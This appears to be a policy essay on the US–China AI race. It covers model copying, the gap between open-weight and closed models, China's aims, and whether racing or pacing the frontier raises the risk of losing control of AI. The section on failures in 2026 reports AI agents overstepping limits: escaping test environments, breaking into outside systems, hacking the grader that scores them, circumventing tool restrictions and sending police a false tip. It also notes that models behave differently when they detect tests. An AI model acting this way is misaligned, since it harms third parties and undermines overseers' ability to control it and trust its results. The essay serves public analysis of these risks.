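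Distillation is harder to prevent. A company distills a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. The company gains some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the research that produced them. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models. Anthropic has an interest in tighter restrictions on China, but there is other evidence of copying. DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT.

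A competitor can also learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods secret. But other companies now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Spies could shorten the gap further. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models sit in the networked data centres of private companies, which are easier to break into than government nuclear laboratories. Thieves have already stolen proprietary data from at least one major AI company.

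Some technological leads have lasted for decades, though. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge two examples, stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to make advanced chips. Copying these technologies takes enormous investment and practical manufacturing knowledge that can't be downloaded. America's lead in AI chips is partly of this kind, so it should last longer than its lead in AI models.

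Copying would also become harder if the leader stopped releasing its best models. Rivals couldn't distil models they had no access to, and they might not learn that a new method worked. A company would have good reason to keep its models private during an intelligence explosion, which would leave espionage as the main way to copy them. Even publicly available models may become harder to imitate. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training them on feedback from their own users, which competitors don't have.

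### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published estimates of China's position concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the best Chinese models are open-weight. The best American models are closed, so people can use them only through the company that made them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, so Raschka puts the gap at about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

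The size of the gap depends heavily on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's parameters on 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, had already used the model online on 23 October, when the gap would have been 52 days by Raschka's method. The gap also depends on the test. Willison reports that a score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Kimi ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in October and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

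Several other groups have measured the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it for general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch, covers hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions AI companies can't see.

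| What the test measured | How far open-weight models were behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, more recent models | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
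| Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because their developers train them on questions similar to the public ones. The gap in hacking matters more to the race argument than the gap in general ability, because cyberattacks are one of the main ways a lead is supposed to become decisive. A six- or seven-month lead in hacking is a meaningful advantage but hardly a monopoly. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model behind Barry's figure, turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

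None of these figures is a forecast of when China will overtake America, because China could stay a few months behind for years.

Unreleased models complicate all of these measurements. The true gap equals the measured gap plus the time American companies keep their best models private, minus the time Chinese companies do. If the measured gap is three months, and American companies wait five months to release a model while Chinese companies wait one, the true gap is seven months. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models, and outsiders don't know how much earlier. The government review introduced in June could make the measurements less accurate, because delaying releases makes America's lead look smaller even if its private research continues at full speed.

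### If a lead is large but temporary

A temporary lead in AI becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop its rival from catching up. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no end short of this. The leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation so convincingly that it submitted for good. Officials who talk of "winning" rarely say whether they would do any of these things. They might reply that America only needs to stop China from doing them, but staying strong enough to resist is less demanding than reaching superintelligence first.

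Kahl expects neither country to win outright. He divides the AI race into competitions over the best models, computing power, the technology the rest of the world adopts, and the use of AI in machines such as robots, vehicles and weapons. America leads in the first two, while China could gain ground in the others with models that are slightly worse but much cheaper. Kahl calls the likely result an asymmetric form of "AI bipolarity".

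Kahl's division matters even if one of the competitions is for superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence could object that it would soon let its owner win all of them by designing better robots and cheaper models, but a weapon design is of little use until a factory has built the weapon. If America had the best models and China the best automated factories, America would find it harder to turn its lead into weapons before China caught up.

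Even if leads in AI are temporary, there is still a case for competing, because a country can use a short lead to make lasting gains. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, which is the danger that worries Prasad and Welch. If China took Taiwan, the island wouldn't become free again when America caught up. This is a good reason to invest in chips, defences and AI research, though some delays may still be acceptable.

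The claim that a country that fell behind could "never catch up" is much weaker. China has stayed within months of the leading public models with about a seventh of America's computing capacity, partly by copying them. If America fell behind, it could copy too, with far more chips to help it catch up. All this evidence predates AI taking over AI research, so it can't rule out a sudden leap that breaks the pattern. But to give China permanent power, that leap would have to be very fast, stay secret or out of America's reach, and defeat American nuclear deterrence before America recovered.

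The comparison between racing and restraint depends heavily on how likely a lead is to become permanent domination. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, restraint made a decisive Chinese advantage 20 percentage points more likely, while racing made loss of control 10 points more likely. If restraint instead makes a Chinese *lead* 20 points more likely, and one such lead in twenty becomes permanent domination, then restraint adds 1 point to the chance of domination and 19 points to the chance of a temporary lead.

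If Chinese domination counts as a loss of 100 and a temporary Chinese lead as a loss of 5, racing prevents an expected loss of about 2. Racing is then the better choice only if loss of control counts as a loss of less than about 20, one-fifth as bad as domination. If half of all Chinese leads became permanent, racing would be the better choice as long as loss of control was no worse than domination.

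## What China is aiming for and what its victory would mean

A country that leads in AI will dominate others only if it tries to. The race argument assumes that China would try, and that it would keep building towards superintelligence even if America slowed down. In the comparison of dangers, these assumptions affect r, the chance of a Chinese victory. The argument also assumes that a Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one, which affects Lr, how bad a Chinese victory would be.

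China doesn't have a single aim. The Communist Party's leaders, the technology companies and the armed forces want different things from AI.

### The party leadership

Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, schools and government services, and they are not trying to reach AGI, Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said they care about making models cheap to run, getting people to use them, and putting AI into robots and vehicles. He repeated this in an interview with Douthat (2026), *Why China Isn’t Worried A.I. Will Replace Its Workers*, but added that some Chinese founders talk about AGI much as Americans do.

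Beijing's March 2026 five-year plan fits this description. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, about five times as many as five years earlier, and reports that Beijing wants AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and a government that expects to run short of workers has good reason to want robots even if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

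However, Chan thinks circumstances partly explain these priorities. Chinese companies can't get enough advanced chips or capital to match the scale of American companies, so they would have to concentrate on efficiency and deployment whatever their leaders preferred. This makes their present conduct weaker evidence of what they would do with ten times as many chips.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson (2025) of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that is wary of Beijing, argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants both AGI and wide deployment and expects each to help the other. He thinks Americans who believe Beijing only wants applications have misread it. As evidence, he cites a state-backed AGI research institute founded in Beijing in 2020 and city measures from 2023 that promised money, data and computing power for "exploring new paths toward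 AGI". He also quotes Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

The institute and the city's measures are solid evidence that parts of the Chinese state pay for AGI research. Xi's words are much weaker evidence, because the Chinese phrase means something closer to getting in early, and Johnson himself translates it elsewhere as "gaining the upper hand". The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which may explain why Johnson's examples include a contest in Inner Mongolia for businesses with new applications. A government can also fund AGI research, as many do, without expecting that whichever country builds it first will rule the others.

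Chan doubts that Chinese policymakers are after AGI but compares their chip programme to the Manhattan Project. The five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, and Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023.

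A country racing for superintelligence would do all this, but so would one that wanted to stop depending on an unfriendly supplier. Chan thinks American restrictions greatly accelerated the programme. After Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 chip to China, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it, to protect the market for Chinese chips. If China's leaders had expected AI to decide the world's future within two or three years, they would have wanted every chip they could get. Their decision would make more sense if they expected a contest lasting decades and were willing to accept slower progress now in exchange for independence later.

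China's leaders also fear how people could use AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that it could help China's enemies wage "cognitive warfare" and threaten its political system, according to VandeHei. Catherine Thorbecke, who wrote the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), thinks Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

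That may be changing. In July Xi made his first known reference to loss of control of AI, though according to DigiChina's *Forum* it is unclear whether he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. In November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop its own goals in an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, but the state-run China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

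People who oppose the race tend to welcome such warnings, but if China's leaders come to see superintelligence as a serious danger, they will probably also see it as worth pursuing. Anyone who believes that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity probably also believes that it could produce extremely powerful weapons.

### The companies and the armed forces

Some Chinese companies say openly that they want superintelligence. Johnson reports that in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (also known as Eddie Wu), called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

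That is about $18 billion a year. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about nine times as much per company. Johnson treats Wu's remark as a sign of what the party-state believes, but Wu also had investors to impress, and Alibaba rents out the computing power that AI needs. His forecast deserves the same skepticism as similar forecasts by American executives.

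The work Chinese laboratories are doing is better evidence of their aims than their stated goals. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 they were trying to close the gap with American companies on self-improving AI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a leading laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but don't yet expect superintelligence. They might reach it anyway, because a company that automates its own research to save money has taken the first step towards an intelligence explosion, even if it didn't intend to.

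Many of these companies would have trouble paying for an effort as large as America's. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, notes that many of them are struggling to make a profit and that the local governments supporting AI are short of cash. The national government could give them far more if it chose to.

Evidence about the armed forces is limited. Chan says only that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review in 2025 that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the military.

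If Triolo is right, China's army is not running a secret Manhattan Project inside the country's best-known AI laboratories. But the laboratories' separation from the army offers limited protection. The army can download open-weight models like anyone else, and Chan told Douthat that the party ultimately shapes the industry's direction, even though the laboratories don't simply follow orders. The army also doesn't need superintelligence for what it most plausibly wants, such as better drones, targeting and cyberattacks. These would be very dangerous for Taiwan but wouldn't give China control of the world.

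### Whether China would go on if America slowed

In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the technology entrepreneur Alvin Wang Graylin calls the belief that China would carry on and win if America paused "complete BS" (Lindsay, in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*). The evidence is mixed. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to continue, since better models attract customers and a pause would give them a chance to win some from American companies. But they also copy American models, so their progress would probably slow if those models stopped improving. Chan thinks copying explains only part of their success and credits them with innovations of their own.

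China would therefore probably keep building better AI, perhaps more slowly. The race argument depends on a stronger claim, that China would pursue decisive power, and the public evidence for that is weak. Rendall and colleagues add that the competition so far lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

They also say that China isn't obviously racing, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because outsiders can count some of China's data centres from space, but they can't see what the computers are doing or know what Xi's advisers tell him. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that China has a secret crash programme, and that such a programme would have had a 50% chance of coming to light by now. Having seen no sign of one, the observer should lower the first estimate to about 18%, which is still too high to ignore.

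Outsiders also cannot know what China's leaders will decide later. Leaders who have little interest in superintelligence today might want it badly once a Chinese laboratory is close to building it.

The earlier invented example assumed that China would certainly seek a decisive advantage, and gave it a 30% chance of gaining one if America showed restraint and a 10% chance if America raced. If there is only a 50% chance that China would seek one, whatever America does, those figures fall to 15% and 5%, and racing reduces the risk by 10 percentage points instead of 20. American restraint would also prevent more accidents if China stayed well short of superintelligence, because Chinese developers wouldn't be running the same risks even if America held back.

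### The German bomb and the missile gap

America has overestimated a rival before. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable, because Germany started a uranium project in 1939.

Early in 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and by that summer the government had settled for a small research programme. The Americans didn't know this when they set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. British intelligence had largely stopped believing in a German bomb by early 1944, and that November American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon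 afterwards because his reason for joining was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and America tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The "missile gap" began with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting about Soviet missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was apparently four, and America had been ahead all along.

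These cases show that capable people can sincerely believe in a race that the other side isn't running, and that a programme can continue after the fear that started it has gone. They are also a reason to be careful with boasts like Wu's. But they don't show that the fear was foolish when it began, because a German bomb would have been so terrible that an American programme was a sensible precaution in 1942, even though the Germans had already given up on building one.

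Two overestimates also don't establish a rule. In September 1949, about three weeks after the Soviet Union had secretly tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA predicted that the Soviets would most likely have one in mid-1953. And the missile gap later became real, since by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than America.

The comparison with China is also imperfect because the Americans were wrong about what Germany and the Soviet Union had, while the main disagreement about China is over what it wants. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so outsiders know much more about what China has. Satellite photographs settled the missile gap, but they can't show a country's intentions. The precedents are a reason to distrust confident claims about r in either direction, and to revise estimates of it when new evidence arrives, which the Manhattan Project's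 leaders failed to do.

### Why a Chinese victory might be much worse

The case for fearing a Chinese victory rests on how the party already governs and what AI would add. Dictatorships have always depended on people who might refuse to obey. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and he went to prison for it. Other commanders obeyed, but the party had learned it couldn't count on every officer. In November 2022 crowds in several Chinese cities protested against covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government abandoned most of its restrictions, though it also had economic reasons.

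The robotic soldiers that Aschenbrenner imagines would not refuse orders as Xu did, and AI surveillance could identify the organisers of a protest before a crowd formed. The government would have much less reason to give way, and the people of China would lose the few ways they have to influence it.

The party could also shape what people believe through AI. It already requires companies to register their models and follow its censorship rules. The Common Sense's *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* warns that credit scores, job searches and teaching software could reward conformity, and that Beijing could export the system. This is a prediction from a commentary site, and much of it hasn't happened. Johnson also expects that if China catches up, the party will influence how AI behaves in the countries that import it.

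China's neighbours would have particular reason to worry. Beijing claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. It put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of covid in 2020, and blocked Lithuanian goods in 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. Both countries held out because they had other customers and strong allies, but no ally could help them against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

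An American government would start with more checks on its power than a Chinese one. Voters can remove it, courts can overrule it, and companies can defy it in public, as Anthropic did over the military use of its models. In China, Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks they had halted his finance company's stock market launch, which would have been the largest in history.

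None of this shows that China would try to rule the world. Its leaders' best-documented aim is to stay in power at home, and they might use a decisive advantage to secure their rule, take Taiwan and make their neighbours defer to them. That would still be a disaster for many millions of people, but a smaller one than world rule. Suppose world rule is a loss of 100, regional domination is a loss of 40, and the two are equally likely. The expected loss, Lr, is then 70.

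### The same power in American hands

Some critics of the race think its supporters assume that an American victory would be much better without examining why. They have a point, because the usual comparison is between China with superintelligence and America as it is today. Elections and courts restrain an American president partly because soldiers, officials and police officers might refuse illegal orders, much as the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989. AI that could replace such people in China could also replace them in America, and a president who ignored a court would then need far fewer people to cooperate.

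Katzke and Futerman worry about a dictator at home, who could be a company's chief executive as well as a politician. If a company built the system first, its chief executive might control something stronger than the government, and could have secretly trained it to obey him. Racing could make such abuses easier. Rendall and colleagues expect it to encourage secrecy and hinder public debate about the risks, and voters and judges can't restrain a project they don't know about.

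People outside both countries have a further reason to doubt that the difference is large. American elections protect Americans, but they gave Iraqis no say in the 2003 invasion. A Taiwanese voter has an obvious reason to prefer an American victory, but someone in a country that both powers have bullied may see less difference between them.

A Chinese victory in the AI race would probably be worse than an American one. China's ruling party already forbids organised opposition, whereas the United States would start with working courts, rival parties and a free press, and might keep them. But an American winner could also abuse its power, and comparing China at its worst with America at its best exaggerates the difference in risk.

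The formula can include this danger as another harm of racing. Suppose racing makes it 40 percentage points more likely that somebody in America gains decisive power, partly because restraint might mean that nobody gains it. If that person has a 10% chance of abusing it in a way that is as bad as an average Chinese victory, racing adds an expected loss of 2.8. The table applies each change in turn to the earlier example, in which racing made loss of control 10 percentage points more likely. All the numbers are invented.

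| Assumptions, each added to those above | Net benefit of racing, before accidents | Racing wins if loss of control counts as less than |
|---|---|---|
| China certainly seeks decisive power, and its victory counts as 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Even chance that China seeks it | 10 | 100 |
| Chinese victory counts as 70 on average | 7 | 70 |
| 10% chance that an American winner abuses the power | 4.2 | 42 |

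If the chance of American abuse were above 25%, racing would be the worse choice even if it caused no accidents. The result is just as sensitive to the accident risk. If haste made loss of control only 1 percentage point more likely instead of 10, the last figure in the table would be 420, and racing would be better unless loss of control was more than four times as bad as Chinese rule over the world.

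## Whether racing makes loss of control more likely

Whether racing is better than restraint can depend on how much racing changes the chance of losing control, which nobody has measured. Most people who fear AI catastrophe expect haste to raise that chance. People who think a lead makes AI development safer expect racing to lower it in the end.

### How haste could cause an accident

Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour they like rather than writing its goals line by line, and Rendall and colleagues explain how this can go wrong. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act differently in use. Testing doesn't rule out these problems, because the most advanced models can often detect a test and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

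Racing leaves less time to find and fix such faults. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance of seeing the fault, compared with 18% if it tests only 2,000. With enough computing power, a company could run all the tests in a day, so haste may do little harm at this stage. Fixing the fault takes longer, because people have to work out why the model misbehaved, change its training, and check that they haven't just taught it to hide the fault.

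Racing could also lead companies to hand research over to AI sooner. An AI that designs its successor's training could pass on an unnoticed fault, and people who no longer follow the work in detail would struggle to find it. Once AI researchers are much faster than human ones, a company that insists on human review of each step will fall behind one that doesn't, so companies would be under the most pressure to drop caution when it mattered most.

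Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, predicts that if Chinese laboratories catch up, American companies will feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In a small example of such hesitation, Trump postponed his AI order in May 2026 because he worried about America's technological lead.

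It is less clear how much of the haste comes from competition with China. American companies compete with each other for customers and investors, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes Amodei's warning that the commercial race will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own. If commercial rivalry is the main cause, officials who talk about beating China add less to the danger than their critics fear, though they may still add a good deal by refusing to regulate the companies.

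Accidents also slow down a company that is racing. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that wants to win therefore has a selfish reason to prevent accidents it would notice. It has much less reason to look for a fault that stays hidden until the system is very powerful, and such a fault is the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

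### The failures of 2026

In the most alarming published case, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of them attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents also used a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations.

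Amodei runs a competing company, but that company, Anthropic, has had failures too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Much of the blame belongs to people. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. It was also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models.

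Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes behaviour that was less severe but harder to excuse. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. According to Fortune, one Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders.

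Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". The Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) describes how Claude, when it could not finish a task as instructed, worked round the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but people give AI unclear instructions every day. Although it judged the real-world harm minimal, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring worked.

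On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. "Many" is vague, and outsiders can't examine the models, but these employees have seen them and would probably be richer if their employers released them. Their doubts therefore deserve more weight than an advertisement that calls a product dangerously powerful.

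These reports are good evidence that developers can't reliably keep their models within set limits. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would try to take over, or could succeed. It would need aims that outlast a single task, the ability to hide them, and the means to withstand a determined effort to shut it down. Claude broke rules to finish jobs that people had given it. The Hugging Face agents came closer, since they acted together against outsiders and against their own grader. But nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His forecast assumes that control improves more slowly than ability.

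The time it took to find the failures is also worrying. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three of the four break-ins. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company that relies on Claude to check Claude might miss faults that the model doesn't recognise or report.

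None of this proves that racing caused the failures, since a company under no pressure could also misconfigure a test. To measure the effect of haste, researchers would need to compare these companies with a laboratory that has equally advanced models and no reason to hurry, and no such laboratory exists.

### The best case for safety through a lead

Aschenbrenner treated the lead as months that America could use for safety work. If the realistic alternative is that the two countries are level and each is afraid to pause for even a week, an American lead could well make an accident less likely.

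In its paper *2028*, Anthropic sets out how the United States could secure a lead over China in AI. In the first scenario, the United States tightens export controls on chips and stops Chinese companies copying American models, which locks in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, it does neither and China catches up. Anthropic also thinks the United States would be more likely to persuade China to cooperate on safety if it were ahead.

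The case for racing rests partly on the claim that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, which Jack Clark had made to the House committee. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When CAISI tested a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures, like Clark's evidence, concern misuse rather than loss of control, and the agents that broke into other people's computers in 2026 came from the two American companies best known for their AI models.

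Anthropic's plan lengthens the lead mainly by slowing China down. Keeping chips from a rival doesn't require any American company to skip a safety test. Someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety therefore has good reason to support export controls, but much less reason to oppose safety rules at home.

By mid-2026 some people in the industry wanted to start using the lead. *Should we pace AI self improvement* examines "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that argued for being able to slow progress towards fully automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build better AI had sped up progress drastically since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents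 might do.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

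He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used it well, but he did not ask for a halt to training. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers. Studying their dangers then would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

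Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. If they slow by more, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead, run the safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and dominate democracies militarily even if no accident happens. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but imagines it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This objection is only partly fair, because Amodei also mentions the risk of a Chinese accident. A more serious problem is that his rule permits the least caution when the lead is shortest, which is when a race is most dangerous.

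Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile Washington Free Beacon editorial, also lists the head of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Trump called the fears a hoax and rejected a slowdown.

Sacks had suspected the companies of regulatory capture, and others doubted their motives too. In June, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, had dismissed an earlier Anthropic proposal, telling Scientific American that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't think the industry should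 police itself.

Amodei's limits would be an odd way to protect Anthropic's position, because they would bind the leading companies and leave smaller ones free to catch up. Altman and Musk also had little to gain from a plan that kept Anthropic in front. But established companies could write standards that later entrants can't afford to meet. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to keep AI chips from China and to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad. These measures would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules.

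### Whether a leader would stop in time

No single company controls a country's lead. Suppose America is six months ahead of China, but its two best laboratories are only three weeks apart. The leading laboratory can pause for three weeks before the other catches up. To use the full six months, both would have to pause together, which would require a law or an agreement, and the administration has published no plan for either.

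Companies have shown that they will pause after a visible failure, as OpenAI did when it paused training and cancelled a release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But Aschenbrenner's plan would require a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion to stop while its AI was producing the most valuable results in the company's history, possibly without any visible failure to justify the decision.

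It would also have to know when to stop. Forecasts are of limited help. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's 2026 paper forecasts it by 2028. Developers also can't rely on good test results if their models recognise the tests. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. If AI had been progressing at ten times its old speed, models would have made nearly six years' worth of progress in that time.

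Even a leader that stops at the right moment may not have enough time. If America is six months ahead, both countries normally advance at the same speed, and China copies nothing while America is stopped, China would catch up after six months.

| Time needed for safety work | If America stops until it finishes | If America stops only until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months ahead, with the work done | It finishes before China catches up |
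| 12 months | 6 months behind, with the work done | Level with China, with half the work undone |

If the safety work takes three months, the plan succeeds and America keeps half of its six-month lead. If it takes twelve, Amodei's condition requires America to resume after six, with no lead left and an AI it doesn't yet know how to control. Leavy (2026) makes the usual complaint in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. That complaint would be fair if America stopped for all twelve months, but Amodei's condition rules that out.

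If America slowed to half speed, China would take twelve months to catch up. America would make six months' worth of normal progress in that time, so it would still gain only six extra months before reaching any given level of ability.

The real margin could be longer or shorter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If China advanced at half its normal speed while America was stopped, the six-month lead would last twelve months, just long enough for the longer job. If Chinese spies stole America's best model on the first day, America would have no lead.

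Parrack thinks that measuring America's lead in months leaves out its main advantage, computing power. He estimates that America has about nine times as much as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. At equal levels of ability, he thinks this would let the American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could instead keep its lead by matching its rival's speed with about 29% of its own computing power, and use the rest for safety work and security.

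This is the most promising way to use a lead for safety, because it doesn't depend on stopping once at the right time. Its weak point is that China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies each held an equal share, each would have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project, a much smaller lead than their combined one. More computers also can't speed up some safety work, such as watching how people use a model over several months.

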